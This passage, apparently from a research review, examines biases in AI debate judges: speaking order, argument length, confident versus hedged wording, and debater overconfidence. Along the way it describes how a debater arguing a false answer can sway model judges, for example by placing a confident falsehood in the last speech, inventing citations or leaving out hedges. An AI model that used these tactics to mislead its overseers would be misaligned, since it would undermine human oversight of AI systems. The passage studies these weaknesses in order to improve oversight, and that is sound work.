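| Group accuracy | 68.8% | 66.4% |

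Speaking first therefore added 21 points to the stronger model's influence and about 2 points to the group's accuracy. The weaker side gained the same amount of influence when it spoke first, since the two sides' shares add up to 100%. The stronger model alone was right 62.3% of the time, less often than the groups, so always following it would not have been the best policy.

Speaking order here affects the debaters' own answers, which is separate from model judges' preference for the last word, though the two effects look like opposites. Only the first speaker in the first round answers without reading anyone else's statement. A weaker model that reads a good argument for another answer may drop its own before stating it. When the stronger model speaks last, it reads two statements that often agree because they come from copies of the same model.

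An invented example shows how much speaking order can matter. Suppose a stronger model and two copies of a weaker model decide by majority. On their own, the stronger model would answer S and the weaker ones W. Each model has a 60% chance of switching if all earlier speakers agree on a different answer, and otherwise keeps its own. If the stronger model speaks first, S wins 60% of the time, because the second speaker switches with that probability and gives S a majority. Otherwise, the last speaker sees a split and keeps W, so S loses. If the stronger model speaks last, both weaker models have already answered W, so S cannot win in that round. The real difference was smaller because the groups had four rounds to change their answers.

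Further results from Xu and colleagues support this account. The stronger model lost less influence by speaking last when it was much more capable than the others. Instructing it to be less agreeable raised its influence when it spoke last by nearly 10 points and the group's accuracy by 1.6 points. Making it more agreeable lowered both. So the disadvantage of speaking last depended partly on how readily the model agreed with the others.

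In a contest, an opening speech can't win over the opponent. Carro and colleagues told their debaters that they could not concede or abandon their stance. The judge reads the speeches only after the debaters have finished, so they can't copy its answer and its opinion can't affect what they write.

Xu and colleagues also describe an experiment by Zhang and colleagues (2026) that helps to reconcile the results. Models wrote their viewpoints independently, and the researchers then varied the order in which other models read them before updating their answers. Viewpoints placed later had more influence. The texts in this experiment were already fixed when they were read, as they are for an outside judge. The first speaker's advantage appeared when the order also determined what each model had read before writing.

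### Separating the last word from the reply

An experiment could separate the judge's preference for the last word from the value of a reply by varying the order of the closing speeches and whether one replies to the other. Each debater writes an opening speech without seeing the other's. Each then writes two closing speeches, the first after reading only the openings and the second after also reading the opponent's first closing speech. The judge sees both openings and one closing speech from each side. In some debates neither closing speech replies to the other, and in others one does. The judge reads each pair of closing speeches twice, once in each order.

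A reply can look strange if it appears before the speech it answers. The debaters should therefore quote each claim they answer and avoid phrases such as "as my opponent has just said". The openings should stay in the same order throughout, so that only the closing speeches move.

The table shows how often debater B would win in three invented cases. B and its opponent are equally good and trade roles across the debates.

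| Closing speeches | Judge favours the last word | Reply improves the argument | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| B replies and comes last | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| B replies but comes first | 35% | 65% | 55% |
| Neither replies, B comes last | 65% | 50% | 55% |
| Neither replies, B comes first | 35% | 50% | 45% |

An ordinary sequential debate provides data only for the first row, where all three explanations predict the same result. The other rows are needed to distinguish them. In the judge model, the last column combines a pull of 0.2 towards the last speech with a reply worth 0.4, which together produce the same 65% as a pull of 0.6 or a reply worth 0.6 alone. In real debates, the effects may not add up this way. A reply might be worth more in last place, where the judge has just read the claim it answers, and comparing the four rows would also show this.

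With 400 debates in each row, a win rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 5 points. Showing the judge the same closing speeches in both orders estimates the last-word effect more precisely, because differences between questions and debaters largely cancel out. The experimenters should also repeat some prompts unchanged to measure how many verdicts change by chance.

How much a reply helps the second debater will depend on the judge. According to *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), some small models that gained nothing from debates about code or mathematics summarised the arguments instead of checking them, and made elementary arithmetic mistakes when they did check. Such a judge may barely tell a sound rebuttal from an empty one, so most of any advantage from speaking last would come from the position itself. A stronger judge might give the second debater just as many wins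 because the rebuttals are good. Running the experiment with both kinds of judge would show whether the same win rate has different causes.

A quicker check uses existing sequential debates. If the experimenter deletes the final speech of a three-round debate, both debaters have replied twice and the first has the last word. A second debater who still wins more than half of these shortened debates must have some other advantage, such as an easier stance. If its win rate falls below half, the result is ambiguous, because the deletion removes some of its arguments as well as the last word.

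## Longer arguments

A swap test cannot measure the effect of length, because lengthening an argument changes its wording, and the new words may add evidence. A judge who prefers the longer argument may therefore be right. The preference is verbosity bias only where it goes beyond what the added content justifies.

In the vacation debate, Alice argued that the judge's passport would not arrive in time for Bali. She could lengthen that argument in several ways.

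| Change | What Alice adds | Should it persuade the judge more? |
|---|---|---|
| Padding | the same claim in other words | no |
| More detail on the same point | the passport office needs six weeks and the flight leaves in four | yes, if the figures are right |
| Another point | it will be the rainy season in Bali | yes, if it is true and matters to the judge |

Raising the word limit lets debaters do all of these at once. In one comparison by Khan and colleagues, GPT-4-Turbo judged most accurately when debaters could only quote the story, less accurately when they could quote and argue, and least accurately when they could argue but not quote. The debaters' own prose mainly helped the side with the wrong answer. The effect of extra length on accuracy can therefore depend on whether the added words are quotation or commentary.

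### Debaters with a higher word limit

Khan and colleagues first suspected a verbosity bias while trying to improve their debaters. In one method, another model criticised a draft argument and the debater revised it. The revised arguments won more often, but they were also much longer, so the researchers could not tell whether they were better. To measure the effect of length, they told Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo to write arguments of 100, 200 or 300 words. These six debaters competed in a tournament over 291 questions, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge.

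The researchers summarised the results as Elo ratings. If two debaters have ratings E₁ and E₂, the first should win with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400)).

A debater that leads by 100 Elo points should win 1/(1 + 10^(−0.25)) ≈ 64% of the time, and one that leads by 400 should win ten debates for every one it loses. Only differences between ratings are meaningful, so Khan and colleagues set one model's rating to zero and chose the others to match the observed win rates as closely as possible. In the simple judge model used earlier for position bias, a 100-point lead equals a pull of about 0.58.

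Ratings rose with the word limit. Khan and colleagues plotted the increase without giving figures and interpreted it as a preference for "lengthier arguments over shorter, more truthful responses". But the tournament did not hold the evidence constant, and a 300-word argument has room for about three times as many quotations as a 100-word one, so some of the increase may have been deserved.

Elo also measures only how often a debater wins. The debaters argued for both right and wrong answers, so longer arguments could raise a debater's rating by making either side more persuasive. A preference for length favours neither debater when both write the same amount, but it can bias the verdict when one writes more. If the longer side gains 100 Elo points and the judge's sensitivity to the truth is 0.90, as in the earlier example, the judge is right 81% of the time when the correct side is longer,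 58% when it is shorter, and 71% when the two are equal.

Length bias, like position bias, hardly lowers average accuracy if the correct side writes the longer argument in half the debates. Experimenters can balance position this way, but debaters choose their own length within the limit. If the debater with the wrong answer usually writes more, perhaps because it has more contrary evidence to explain away, accuracy could approach 58%.

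Khan and colleagues therefore asked for arguments of about 100 words and rejected any under 70 or over 150. They chose this range after checking how closely the models kept to a target length. GPT-4-Turbo stayed near it, while Claude sometimes overshot by 70 words. The program generated three candidates for each argument. When too few fell within the range, it truncated the overlong ones and added a note saying so, which may itself have influenced the judge.

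The limit reduced differences in length, but one argument could still be more than twice as long as the other.

### What longer arguments do to human judges

Before adopting that limit, Khan and colleagues tested arguments of 80 to 110 words and of 300 to 350 words on human judges. In each condition, both debaters wrote at the same length, so the trial could show whether judges decide better with more to read, but not whether they favour the longer of two arguments.

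The trial gives no sign that length had a large effect on accuracy. Khan and colleagues plotted the results and reported only that accuracy in debates without judge participation stayed between 86% and 92% across all their experiments. If that range covers short and long debates separately, their accuracy differed by at most six points. The trial was too small to show much more. Its 578 judgements covered 32 questions and included consultancies, in which a single model argues for one answer and responds to questions, as well as debates. If the judgements were split evenly between the formats and the lengths, each length had about 145 debate verdicts, and a difference in accuracy would have a margin of error of about 7 points.

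Of the 21 judges, 16 replied to a survey. Nine of them (56%) said that longer debate arguments were easier to judge, and six (38%) saw no difference. They answered before the length trial began, so they were recalling debates in which nobody had controlled argument length. An argument that is easy to judge can also still lead to the wrong verdict, since a fluent, detailed case for a false answer may feel easier to assess than a terse case for a true one.

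Other findings from the same judges suggest why longer arguments might both help and hurt. In the survey, 81% of the judges said they relied mostly on quotations, and longer arguments can contain more of them. Khan and colleagues found that in 67% of the debates that judges got wrong, the debater arguing for the correct answer had chosen its quotations poorly. More space would give that debater more chances to include the decisive passage. But in 25% of the wrong verdicts, the judge had misread the debate or missed key evidence, and more text could make such mistakes more common.

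Length could also have distorted the comparison between debate and consultancy, because a debate has two speakers and its judges had been reading about twice as many words. In their next trial, Khan and colleagues gave consultants twice as many words per argument as debaters. Debate still produced more accurate verdicts, so its advantage did not depend on the longer transcript.

In *The Effects of Involvement on Responses to Argument Quantity and Quality* (1984), the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo proposed that readers who care little about an issue agree with a message because it gives many reasons, without examining them. They expected readers with a personal stake to examine the reasons.

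In one of their experiments, students read a case for making seniors at their university pass a comprehensive exam. Some believed the exam would start soon enough to affect them, and others believed it was years away. The case contained either three or nine arguments, all strong or all weak. The number of arguments mattered more to students who thought the exam would not affect them (uninvolved readers), while the quality mattered more to those who thought it would (involved readers). In another experiment, adding three weak arguments to three strong ones increased agreement among uninvolved readers but not among involved ones.

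Petty and Cacioppo varied the number of points rather than the number of words. Wendy Wood, Carl Kallgren and Rebecca Preisler (1985) came closer to testing padding by giving readers a short or a wordier version of the same arguments about environmental preservation. Readers who could recall little about the subject found the wordier version more persuasive, while those who could recall more responded to the strength of the arguments instead. Extra length is easier to justify when it adds detail. In a meta-analysis, Daniel O'Keefe (1998) found that messages that spelled out their supporting evidence more fully were somewhat more persuasive on average.

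AI debate judges who are paid to find the right answer have a reason to examine the arguments, as Petty and Cacioppo's involved readers did. But they usually know little about the subject, like the readers whom Wood and colleagues found easier to sway with extra words. Even careful judges may therefore be swayed by padding when they cannot check a claim.

### Newer model judges

There is little evidence on how model judges treat the length of debate speeches. In *Debatable Intelligence*, Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues (2025) had 23 models rate 631 opening speeches from 1 to 5 and compared the ratings with those of 15 people per speech. The speeches averaged 614 words, but the researchers did not test whether length affected the ratings. Strong model judges ranked the speeches much as people did but gave lower scores overall, especially to speeches generated by older software.

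Sternlicht and colleagues selected five judges for a further test, and these judges rated speeches by GPT-4.1 above those of expert human debaters. The researchers asked for 600 words and deleted sentences from the end of any speech that exceeded the limit, so GPT-4.1 did not get its higher ratings by writing at great length. They suggest that clear structure may have helped. GPT-4.1's speeches had paragraphs, an introduction and a summary, whereas the human speeches were transcripts of live performances.

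They also analysed the reasons some judges gave for their scores. The most common reasons concerned coherence, relevance and the strength of the arguments. Length was not among the ten most common compliments or complaints, though repetition was among the complaints. These explanations are weak evidence, since a model may react to length without mentioning it. The ratings would provide a better test. If a model scored long speeches higher than its usual agreement with the human raters would predict, it would be favouring length more than people do.

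Lukassen and colleagues came closer to holding content fixed, although they used answers to mathematics and science questions instead of debates. GPT-4-Turbo wrote two correct and complete answers to each question, one clearer than the other. It then expanded an answer with redundant sentences, under instructions to add no new information. In one example, a calculation of a pen's price grew from about 40 words to about 80 with no added steps.

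Lukassen and colleagues started from the CALM benchmark, which pads only the worse answer, on the assumption that judges prefer longer answers. They also padded the better answer. GPT-3.5 Turbo favored padded answers, but the five language models from 2026 penalized them. Padding the better answer made all five of these models, and three of the eight typed decision models, switch away from it often enough to count as biased under the researchers' five-point rule.

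CALM's original test could hardly have detected a penalty for padding. The 2026 language models already chose the better answer 94% to 98% of the time when neither answer was padded. If padding made the worse answer look worse, at most 2% to 6% of their verdicts could change, and every change would be a correction. A judge that penalizes padding would therefore appear robust or even slightly more accurate.

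It is less certain that this penalty for padding is a bias. Every judge had instructions to ignore length, but the two answers differed mainly in clarity, and padding makes an answer less clear, so a judge that switched to the shorter answer may have been applying a legitimate standard. The padding also changed more than length. In the pen example, it added phrases such as "firmly concluded" and "exactly", which make the answer sound more certain. The experiment shows that empty repetition no longer leads these judges to prefer an answer, at least on questions where both answers are correct.

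Judges that resist redundant sentences may still be swayed by other kinds of elaboration. In a study by Li and colleagues, cited by Lukassen and colleagues, Jev did not prefer the longer of two answers, but its accuracy fell by 8.8 points when the worse answer was written more elaborately. A skilled debater is more likely to elaborate than to repeat itself, so tests with redundant sentences may make judges look safer than they are.

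### Adjusting scores for length

Researchers can try to remove the effect of length from the results instead of limiting length itself. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) does this for AlpacaEval, a test in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline model. The unadjusted test was easy to game. The baseline model scores 50% against itself by definition, but its win rate fell to 22.9% when the researchers asked it to be concise and rose to 64.3% when they asked for as much detail as possible.

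Their correction asks what the win rate would be if both answers had the same length. It starts with a regression, which estimates how much each of several factors contributes to the verdicts. In simplified form,

P(the model's answer wins) = σ(q + t + φ × tanh(d)).

Here σ is the same function as in the earlier judge model, q is the general difference in quality between the two models, and t is how the particular instruction affects their chances. The length difference d is the number of characters or words by which the model's answer exceeds the baseline's, divided by the standard deviation of such differences. Because tanh flattens out for large values, each further increase in length has less effect. The coefficient φ is the strength of the length effect for that model.

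The regression estimates φ from the variation across a model's answers. If a model wins more often on the instructions where it writes more, φ is positive. Setting d to zero then removes the length term and gives the adjusted win rate. Suppose q is −0.4, t is zero, φ is 1 and the model's answers are always one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. Since tanh(1) is about 0.76, the model wins σ(0.36) ≈ 59% of comparisons before the adjustment and σ(−0.4) ≈ 40% after it.

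For the baseline model, the adjustment narrowed the range between the concise and detailed versions to 41.9–51.6%. It also raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking of 38 models and that of Chatbot Arena, where people vote on models' answers, from 0.94 to 0.98. The evidence for this second improvement is weaker (p = 0.07).

The method treats any advantage from length as undeserved. If a model writes more on the subjects it knows best, the regression can't separate the effect of its knowledge from the effect of its word count, and the adjustment removes both. A developer could also exploit this to help a weak model by deliberately shortening the answers the model gets wrong. The regression would then attribute the losses to brevity, and the adjustment would discount them. To make this harder, Dubois and colleagues limited how large φ could become, so the regression attributes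 more of a poor result to the model itself.

*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) checks a model judge directly against human preferences. GPT-4 answered the AlpacaEval instructions in several styles, and both people and the judge compared its answers with the baseline's. The table gives the share of comparisons that GPT-4's answers won.

| Style of answer | Human judges | Model judge, unadjusted | Model judge, adjusted for length |
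|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 11% | 16% | 35% |
| Detailed | 62% | 66% | 54% |
| Improved quality | 67% | 70% | 49% |

People preferred the improved answers two to one, but after the adjustment those answers scored no better than the baseline. The concise answers gained 19 points that people would not have given them. In all three rows, the unadjusted verdicts were closer to human preferences.

This does not necessarily contradict Dubois and colleagues, who compared rankings of different models, whose usual answer lengths may depend heavily on style and training. The table compares answers by a single model under different instructions, and asking for better answers probably adds content as well as words. A length adjustment can therefore improve a ranking of models and still be a misleading guide to why one answer beats another.

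*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* proposes comparing each answer with a baseline answer of similar length instead. With this method, the model judge came within about a point of human preferences for all three styles. Matching lengths avoids estimating a length effect, but it requires baseline answers written at several lengths, and their content will vary as well.

The regression could also correct individual verdicts. Suppose a judge gives the longer side a 60% chance of being right, which is 0.41 in log-odds, and the estimated length effect is 0.5. Subtracting that effect leaves −0.09, or 48%, which reverses the verdict. In debates with known answers, researchers can check whether such reversals improve accuracy. If they do, the adjustment was mostly removing bias, but if accuracy falls, at least part of the longer arguments' advantage was justified. Accuracy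 is a better standard than human preference, since people may also be biased toward longer arguments.

### More rounds

Extra rounds also lengthen a debate, but they let each side respond to the other. Khan and colleagues ran debates of up to six rounds between copies of GPT-4-Turbo. Weaker judges such as GPT-3.5-Turbo became significantly less accurate after two rounds. GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy as a judge stayed steady, and model judges did best after only one or two rounds.

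Khan and colleagues still chose three rounds for their main experiments, because each side could then criticise the other in the second round and defend itself in the third. In the survey, 44% of their human judges said additional rounds would be useful, and none said they usually decided after the first round. No trial tested whether more rounds would have made the judges more accurate.

Debaters' poor use of the extra space may explain part of the decline. Khan and colleagues found that debaters with the correct answer often repeated quotations from earlier rounds instead of finding new ones. Later rounds would then lengthen the transcript without adding much evidence. A weak judge has to find the decisive quotation among more claims and counterclaims, and may lose track of it.

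Khan and colleagues also suggested that the debater with the wrong answer becomes more persuasive to model judges as rounds continue. But when GPT-4-Turbo rated possible speeches for each round in their study, it gave speeches for the wrong answer a lower chance of winning in later rounds and speeches for the correct answer a higher one. It rated each speech against a placeholder reply, not a real opponent's, so the ratings may not predict its verdicts on complete debates. Still, the ratings fit GPT-4-Turbo's steady accuracy better than the suggestion does, and the suggestion may apply only to weaker judges.

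The experiment can't show whether weaker judges did worse because there were more exchanges or because there was more text. At 150 words per speech, two rounds contain at most 600 words and six rounds at most 1,800. A further test could hold the total at 900 words by comparing three rounds of 150-word speeches with six rounds of 75-word speeches. If GPT-3.5-Turbo did equally well in both, the length of the transcript would be the more likely cause of its decline. If it did worse with six rounds, the cause could be either the additional exchanges or the shorter speeches, and a third condition with six rounds of 150-word speeches would help to tell which.

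## Confident tone and assertive wording

The redundant sentences in Lukassen and colleagues' padding test made answers both longer and more certain in tone. A debater can also sound more certain without writing more. "The passage proves that the captain lied" has the same number of words as "The passage suggests that the captain lied", and both claims may be based on the same quotation.

Researchers use "overconfidence" both for debaters who claim more certainty than their case supports and for judges who are too sure of their verdicts. One can occur without the other, since a debater who claims to be certain may barely persuade the judge. Evidence is mixed on whether confident judges are more accurate. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), highly confident verdicts were more reliable, while in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive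 Biases* (2026), the most confident judges were right less than half the time. A debater can also sound more confident than it is, for example by writing "undoubtedly" while expecting to lose.

### When confidence is evidence

A speaker's confidence is evidence that a claim is true if the speaker expresses more confidence when right than when wrong. Calibrated speakers meet this condition because 90% of the claims they call 90% certain are true, compared with 60% of the claims they call 60% certain.

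Suppose Cara and Max answer yes-or-no questions, and each is right 75% of the time. Cara is calibrated, and she is 90% sure of half her answers and 60% sure of the rest. Max always says he is certain. If their mistakes are independent, a judge who knows both records but nothing about the question can work out who is probably right when they disagree.

| Cara's stated confidence | Odds from Cara's record | Odds against her from Max's record | Chance that Cara is right |
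|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| 60% | 1.5 to 1 | 3 to 1 | 33% |

The judge should side with Cara when she is 90% sure and with Max when she is only 60% sure. This policy gives the right answer in 70% of their disagreements. A judge who always follows the more confident speaker picks Max every time and is right in only 50% of them.

Cara says "90%" for 60% of her right answers but only 20% of her wrong ones, so the judge can infer that an answer she gives with "90%" is more likely to be right than one she gives without it. Max says "certain" for all of his answers, right or wrong, so the judge learns nothing from the word beyond what his record shows.

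A debate judge usually has no such record. Experimenters also assign the answers, so a debater given each side equally often will argue for the wrong answer in half its debates, and it tries to win all of them. If it sounds equally confident on both sides, the judge should ignore its tone, as with Max's "certain".

### The confidence heuristic

People often treat confidence as a sign of knowledge even when it is not. *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* (Price and Stone, 2004) called this the confidence heuristic. In three experiments, college students compared two fictional financial advisors who estimated the chances that various stocks would rise. One was reasonably well calibrated, and the other gave more extreme estimates than the results justified.

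According to Wake Forest University's *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001), the advisors assessed 24 stocks and were right about the same number, but two thirds of the students would have hired the overconfident one. In the third experiment, the advisors' confidence also affected how many correct calls the students thought each had made.

The students may have had a better reason for preferring the extreme advisor than these results suggest. If a stock rises, an advisor who gave it a 90% chance came closer to the outcome than one who gave it 70%. Students who noticed the extreme advisor's correct forecasts more than its incorrect ones would prefer that advisor even if tone did not influence them.

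Confidence can hurt a speaker's credibility once listeners see the speaker make a mistake. *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007) tested this with fictional court testimony. In the first of its two experiments, as described by Jarrett (2007) in *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error*, 48 students read one of four versions of a transcript. The key witness was either sure or unsure, and either did or did not make a mistake about when a thief had left a room. Students found the confident witness more credible than the unsure one, unless the witness had made the mistake, in which case they found the unsure witness more credible.

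The second experiment, with 103 participants, was closer to a debate because two witnesses gave conflicting accounts of a car accident. Participants at first believed the confident witness more, but they found the unsure witness more credible after learning that both had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day. Both mistakes were unrelated to the accident, so the reversal must have come from how sure each witness had been.

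MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney concluded from two further experiments with opposing witnesses that neither confidence nor accuracy alone explains credibility. People assume that confidence indicates accuracy until they learn how well the two match. *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration* reports that children aged five and six used a speaker's confidence and accuracy but, unlike adults, did not consider whether the two matched.

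Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, suspected that the stock and witness experiments disagreed because mistakes were easier to notice in the testimony. They asked 184 people to estimate strangers' weights from photographs, with help from a fictional advisor who was about 95% or 30% confident. For the first five photographs, participants learned the true weight after each estimate. Confidence helped accurate advisors, but participants gave low credibility ratings to confident advisors who had been wrong.

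In a second study, participants either received no information about the advisor's accuracy or had to pay for it. Confident advisors now had more influence whether or not they were accurate. Participants were also less interested in buying an advisor's record when the advisor was more confident. Confidence can therefore discourage people from checking whether it is justified.

The evidence is mixed on whether careful thinkers favor confident advisors. Price and Stone's third experiment suggested that people who enjoy effortful thinking more strongly preferred the overconfident advisor. In *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, Palmeira and Heath (2025) found instead that reflective thinkers considered moderately confident advisors more expert than highly confident ones. That difference disappeared when the situation left little room for doubt. Enjoying thinking and reflecting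 before answering are different traits, which may explain part of the disagreement.

### What an opponent can expose

In a debate, the opponent can point out mistakes that the judge would otherwise have to find alone. If judges behave like the participants in the witness experiments, a false claim should hurt a debater more when it is made with certainty than when it is made cautiously.

A short calculation shows why this can be reasonable. Suppose a judge thinks there is an 80% chance that a speaker's wording is reliable, meaning that claims the speaker calls "certain" are true 99% of the time and claims the speaker calls "probable" are true 70% of the time. If the wording is unreliable, the speaker's claims are true 60% of the time however they are worded. The judge then learns that one claim was false.

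| Wording the speaker uses | Expected share of true claims before the error | After the error |
|---|---|---|
| "certain" | 91% | 64% |
| "probable" | 68% | 67.5% |

A speaker whose "certain" claims are almost always true would rarely make an error, so when a confident speaker makes one, the judge nearly stops believing that the speaker is that reliable. An error from a cautious speaker is unsurprising and changes the judge's opinion little. The cautious speaker ends up slightly more credible, just as the unsure witness did.

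This protection is weaker in a debate than in the experiments. Tenney and colleagues' participants learned about the mistakes as facts, whereas a debate judge usually hears of a mistake only from the opponent, and the accused debater can confidently deny it, so the judge needs some way to check. In Khan and colleagues' debates, the tool that marked genuine quotations could let judges detect an invented quotation, but not a genuine one taken out of context.

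A confident falsehood is safest in the last speech, because the opponent cannot answer it. If both debaters claim certainty and each exposes an error by the other, both lose credibility.

### Hedges and certainty markers

An experimenter can measure how tone affects a model judge by adding expressions of doubt or certainty to an answer without changing its content. Lee and colleagues (2024) did this in *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?*, using a benchmark called EMBER. GPT-4o inserted phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" or "very confidently" into existing answers, and people checked the results.

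In one part of EMBER, judges chose between a correct and an incorrect answer to each of 823 instructions. Lee and colleagues presented every pair in both orders and averaged the results. The table shows judge accuracy.

| Judge | No markers | Only correct answer hedged | Only wrong answer hedged | Only correct answer marked certain | Correct answer hedged, wrong one marked certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
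| Llama-3-8B | 77% | 47% | 94% | 67% | 52% |
| Llama-3-70B | 89% | 72% | 96% | 83% | 76% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 77% | 58% | 90% | 70% | 63% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 93% | 86% | 95% | 90% | 89% |
| GPT-4o | 93% | 88% | 96% | 91% | 90% |

Hedges made an answer less likely to win with every judge, but certainty markers did not help. All five judges were less accurate when the correct answer carried a certainty marker than when neither answer did, possibly because the markers often sound odd. One example in the benchmark reads that five seconds "is very confidently the same as 5,000 milliseconds". Judges may penalize such a sentence for its style, so the results do not rule out an advantage for naturally confident prose.

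GPT-4o's accuracy changed by only 8 percentage points depending on which answer was hedged, but most of these choices were easy. In the simple judge model used earlier for position bias, that change corresponds to a pull of about 0.6 against the hedged answer. With the same pull, the side that did not hedge would win about 65% of evenly balanced debates.

Lee and colleagues also compared answers from a stronger and a weaker GPT model, with Llama-3-70B as the judge. The stronger model won 58.6% of comparisons with its original wording and 22.8% after the researchers added hedges to its answers. A developer who used this judge for training would teach models to leave out hedges even when their answers are uncertain.

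Human judges barely reacted to the markers. Three people graded 100 answers in each wording, and their accuracy was 87.3% for plain answers, 87.3% for confidently worded ones and 87.0% for hedged ones. But these graders could compare each answer with a reference answer. The witness experiments suggest that people rely on a speaker's confidence when they have no better evidence, and a debate judge's situation is closer to that.

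### Confident and cautious versions of whole texts

In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5 write a confident and a cautious version of each of 504 machine-learning papers, and told it to preserve the evidence and the scope of every claim. Six models then reviewed the papers, seeing one version at a time and giving it an overall rating from 1 to 10.

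All six reviewers favoured the confident versions, which received the higher rating 1.3 to 7 times as often as the cautious ones. The preference was strongest for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which rated the confident version higher for 40% of papers and the cautious version higher for 6%. With an acceptance cut-off of 4.5, it accepted only the confident version of 21% of papers and only the cautious version of 2.8%.

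Those reversals were common partly because Sonnet's average rating was close to the cut-off. GPT-5.5 gave lower ratings. It accepted the confident version and rejected the cautious one for 5.6% of papers, and did the reverse for 1%.

Macharla Vasu and colleagues also tested versions rewritten with features of native and non-native English. These made little difference to the ratings, so rewriting alone does not explain the preference. Caution seems to have mattered more than confidence. All six reviewers rated the cautious versions below the originals, but only two rated the confident versions significantly above them. The cautious versions contained 13.6 hedges per 1,000 words, compared with 1.5 in the originals and 0.8 in the confident versions.

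In a further test with three reviewers, adding hedges to the confident versions lowered the ratings from all three. Removing words such as "clearly" had a significant effect only on Claude Sonnet 4.6. So a debater may gain more by avoiding hedges than by adding emphatic words.

This preference is a bias only if the content stayed the same. In one sample passage, a framework for rewriting papers "while preserving" their content became one "seeking to preserve" it, which a careful reader could take as a weaker claim. The cautious versions also scored lowest on the researchers' automated check for factual consistency, at 0.895 out of 1, and removing the hedges and emphatic words raised the score to 0.935. Some of the lower ratings may therefore be a fair response to papers that claimed less.

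The effect of assertive wording also depends on the judging instructions. In *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), more assertive wording for one candidate answer shifted model judges' verdicts by about 4 to 11 percentage points under an ordinary prompt. The shift was at most 2 points under one alternative prompt. Under another, which apparently led judges to reward qualities such as fluency and authority, it was 8 to 14 points.

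### Assertive falsehoods and false citations

In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) used 500 questions from TruthfulQA, a question set designed to elicit common misconceptions. For each question, a model rewrote the wrong answer as an indisputable fact and the right answer as a tentative opinion. In a separate test, the wrong answer instead cited invented research.

| Judge | Accuracy, assertive falsehood | Accuracy, falsehood with invented citation |
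|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99% | 79% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 92% | 71% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 93% | 51% |

Invented citations were far more effective than an assertive tone. Besides changing the wording, they added a claim that evidence exists, and the judges had no way to look it up. The citation test did not fully isolate the effect of citations, since at least one correct answer in it was also hedged. Yin and colleagues did not report accuracy on the unaltered answers, so the table cannot show how many errors the tone caused.

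Warning the judges about confident wording raised the accuracy of gpt-oss-120b and Gemma on the assertive falsehoods to 96%. But the confident answer was wrong in every pair, so a judge that simply rejected confident answers would score well on this test and make mistakes whenever the confident answer was right. The warning also needs testing on pairs where the confident answer is correct.

In a debate, tone normally comes with an argument. Agarwal and Khanna (2025), in *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, had one copy of a model explain the correct answer to a TruthfulQA question in neutral language while a second copy defended a false answer in forceful, emotional language. Each wrote one speech without seeing the other's, and a third copy chose which answer was correct. They tested five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, randomised the order of the speeches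 and raised the word limit in steps from 30 to 300.

Their main measure weights each wrong verdict by the judge's confidence in it, not the debater's:

(total confidence in wrong verdicts) / (total confidence in all verdicts).

If a hypothetical judge is wrong in 3 debates out of 10, with an average confidence of 0.8 when wrong and 0.5 when right, its error rate weighted by confidence is 2.4/5.9, or about 41%. This is higher than its unweighted error rate of 30% because the judge is more confident when it is wrong.

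Most of the models were hardest to mislead when speeches were limited to 90 to 120 words. Agarwal and Khanna suggest that shorter speeches left out necessary detail and longer ones gave the persuader more room for emotional appeals. With longer speeches, Mistral 7B became easier to mislead again, while Phi-4 stayed fairly steady.

These results do not isolate the effect of tone, because the persuader and the explainer also made different arguments. Some judges may also have believed the misconception before reading either speech. To separate these effects, an experimenter could write each side's case once, then produce neutral and assertive versions with the same claims and quotations. Testing judges on all four combinations would show how much an assertive tone helps, and whether it helps true and false answers equally. Repeating the experiment with debates of several rounds would show whether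 an opponent's rebuttals reduce the effect.

### Debaters who both expect to win

Tone would still be useful to a judge if debaters sounded more confident when they had the better case. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, measured how likely debaters thought they were to win. Ten models held 60 debates on six policy motions. The two sides spoke simultaneously, each giving an opening, a rebuttal and a final speech. After each speech, the debater privately bet between 0 and 100 on its chance of winning.

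Since only one side can win, two well-calibrated bets should add up to about 100. The average bet was 72.9 after the opening speeches and rose to 83.3 by the end, so the two sides' final bets added up to about 167 on average. In 61.7% of debates, both sides' final bets were above 75.

The researchers repeated the experiment with debates between copies of the same model. They also tried telling the debaters that their chance of winning was 50%, and showing each side the other's bets.

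| Debate | Average bet after opening | After final speech |
|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9 | 83.3 |
| Identical copies | 64.1 | 75.2 |
| Identical copies, told the chance is 50% | 50.0 | 57.1 |
| Identical copies, bets visible to both | 63.5 | 74.2 |

Even debaters who knew their chance of winning was 50% became more confident as they argued. The increase was smaller, from 67.0 to 70.1, when they were prompted to consider how the opponent could win. Human debaters are overconfident too. Prasad and Nguyen cite a study of US college debaters who put their chance of winning at 65% on average, though their estimates varied much more than the models'.

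Even when both sides bet high, their confidence could still help a judge if, for example, the stronger side always bet 90 and the weaker side 76. Prasad and Nguyen could not test whether the stronger side bet more, because the six AI judges they used to pick winners often disagreed with one another and sometimes with their own earlier verdicts.

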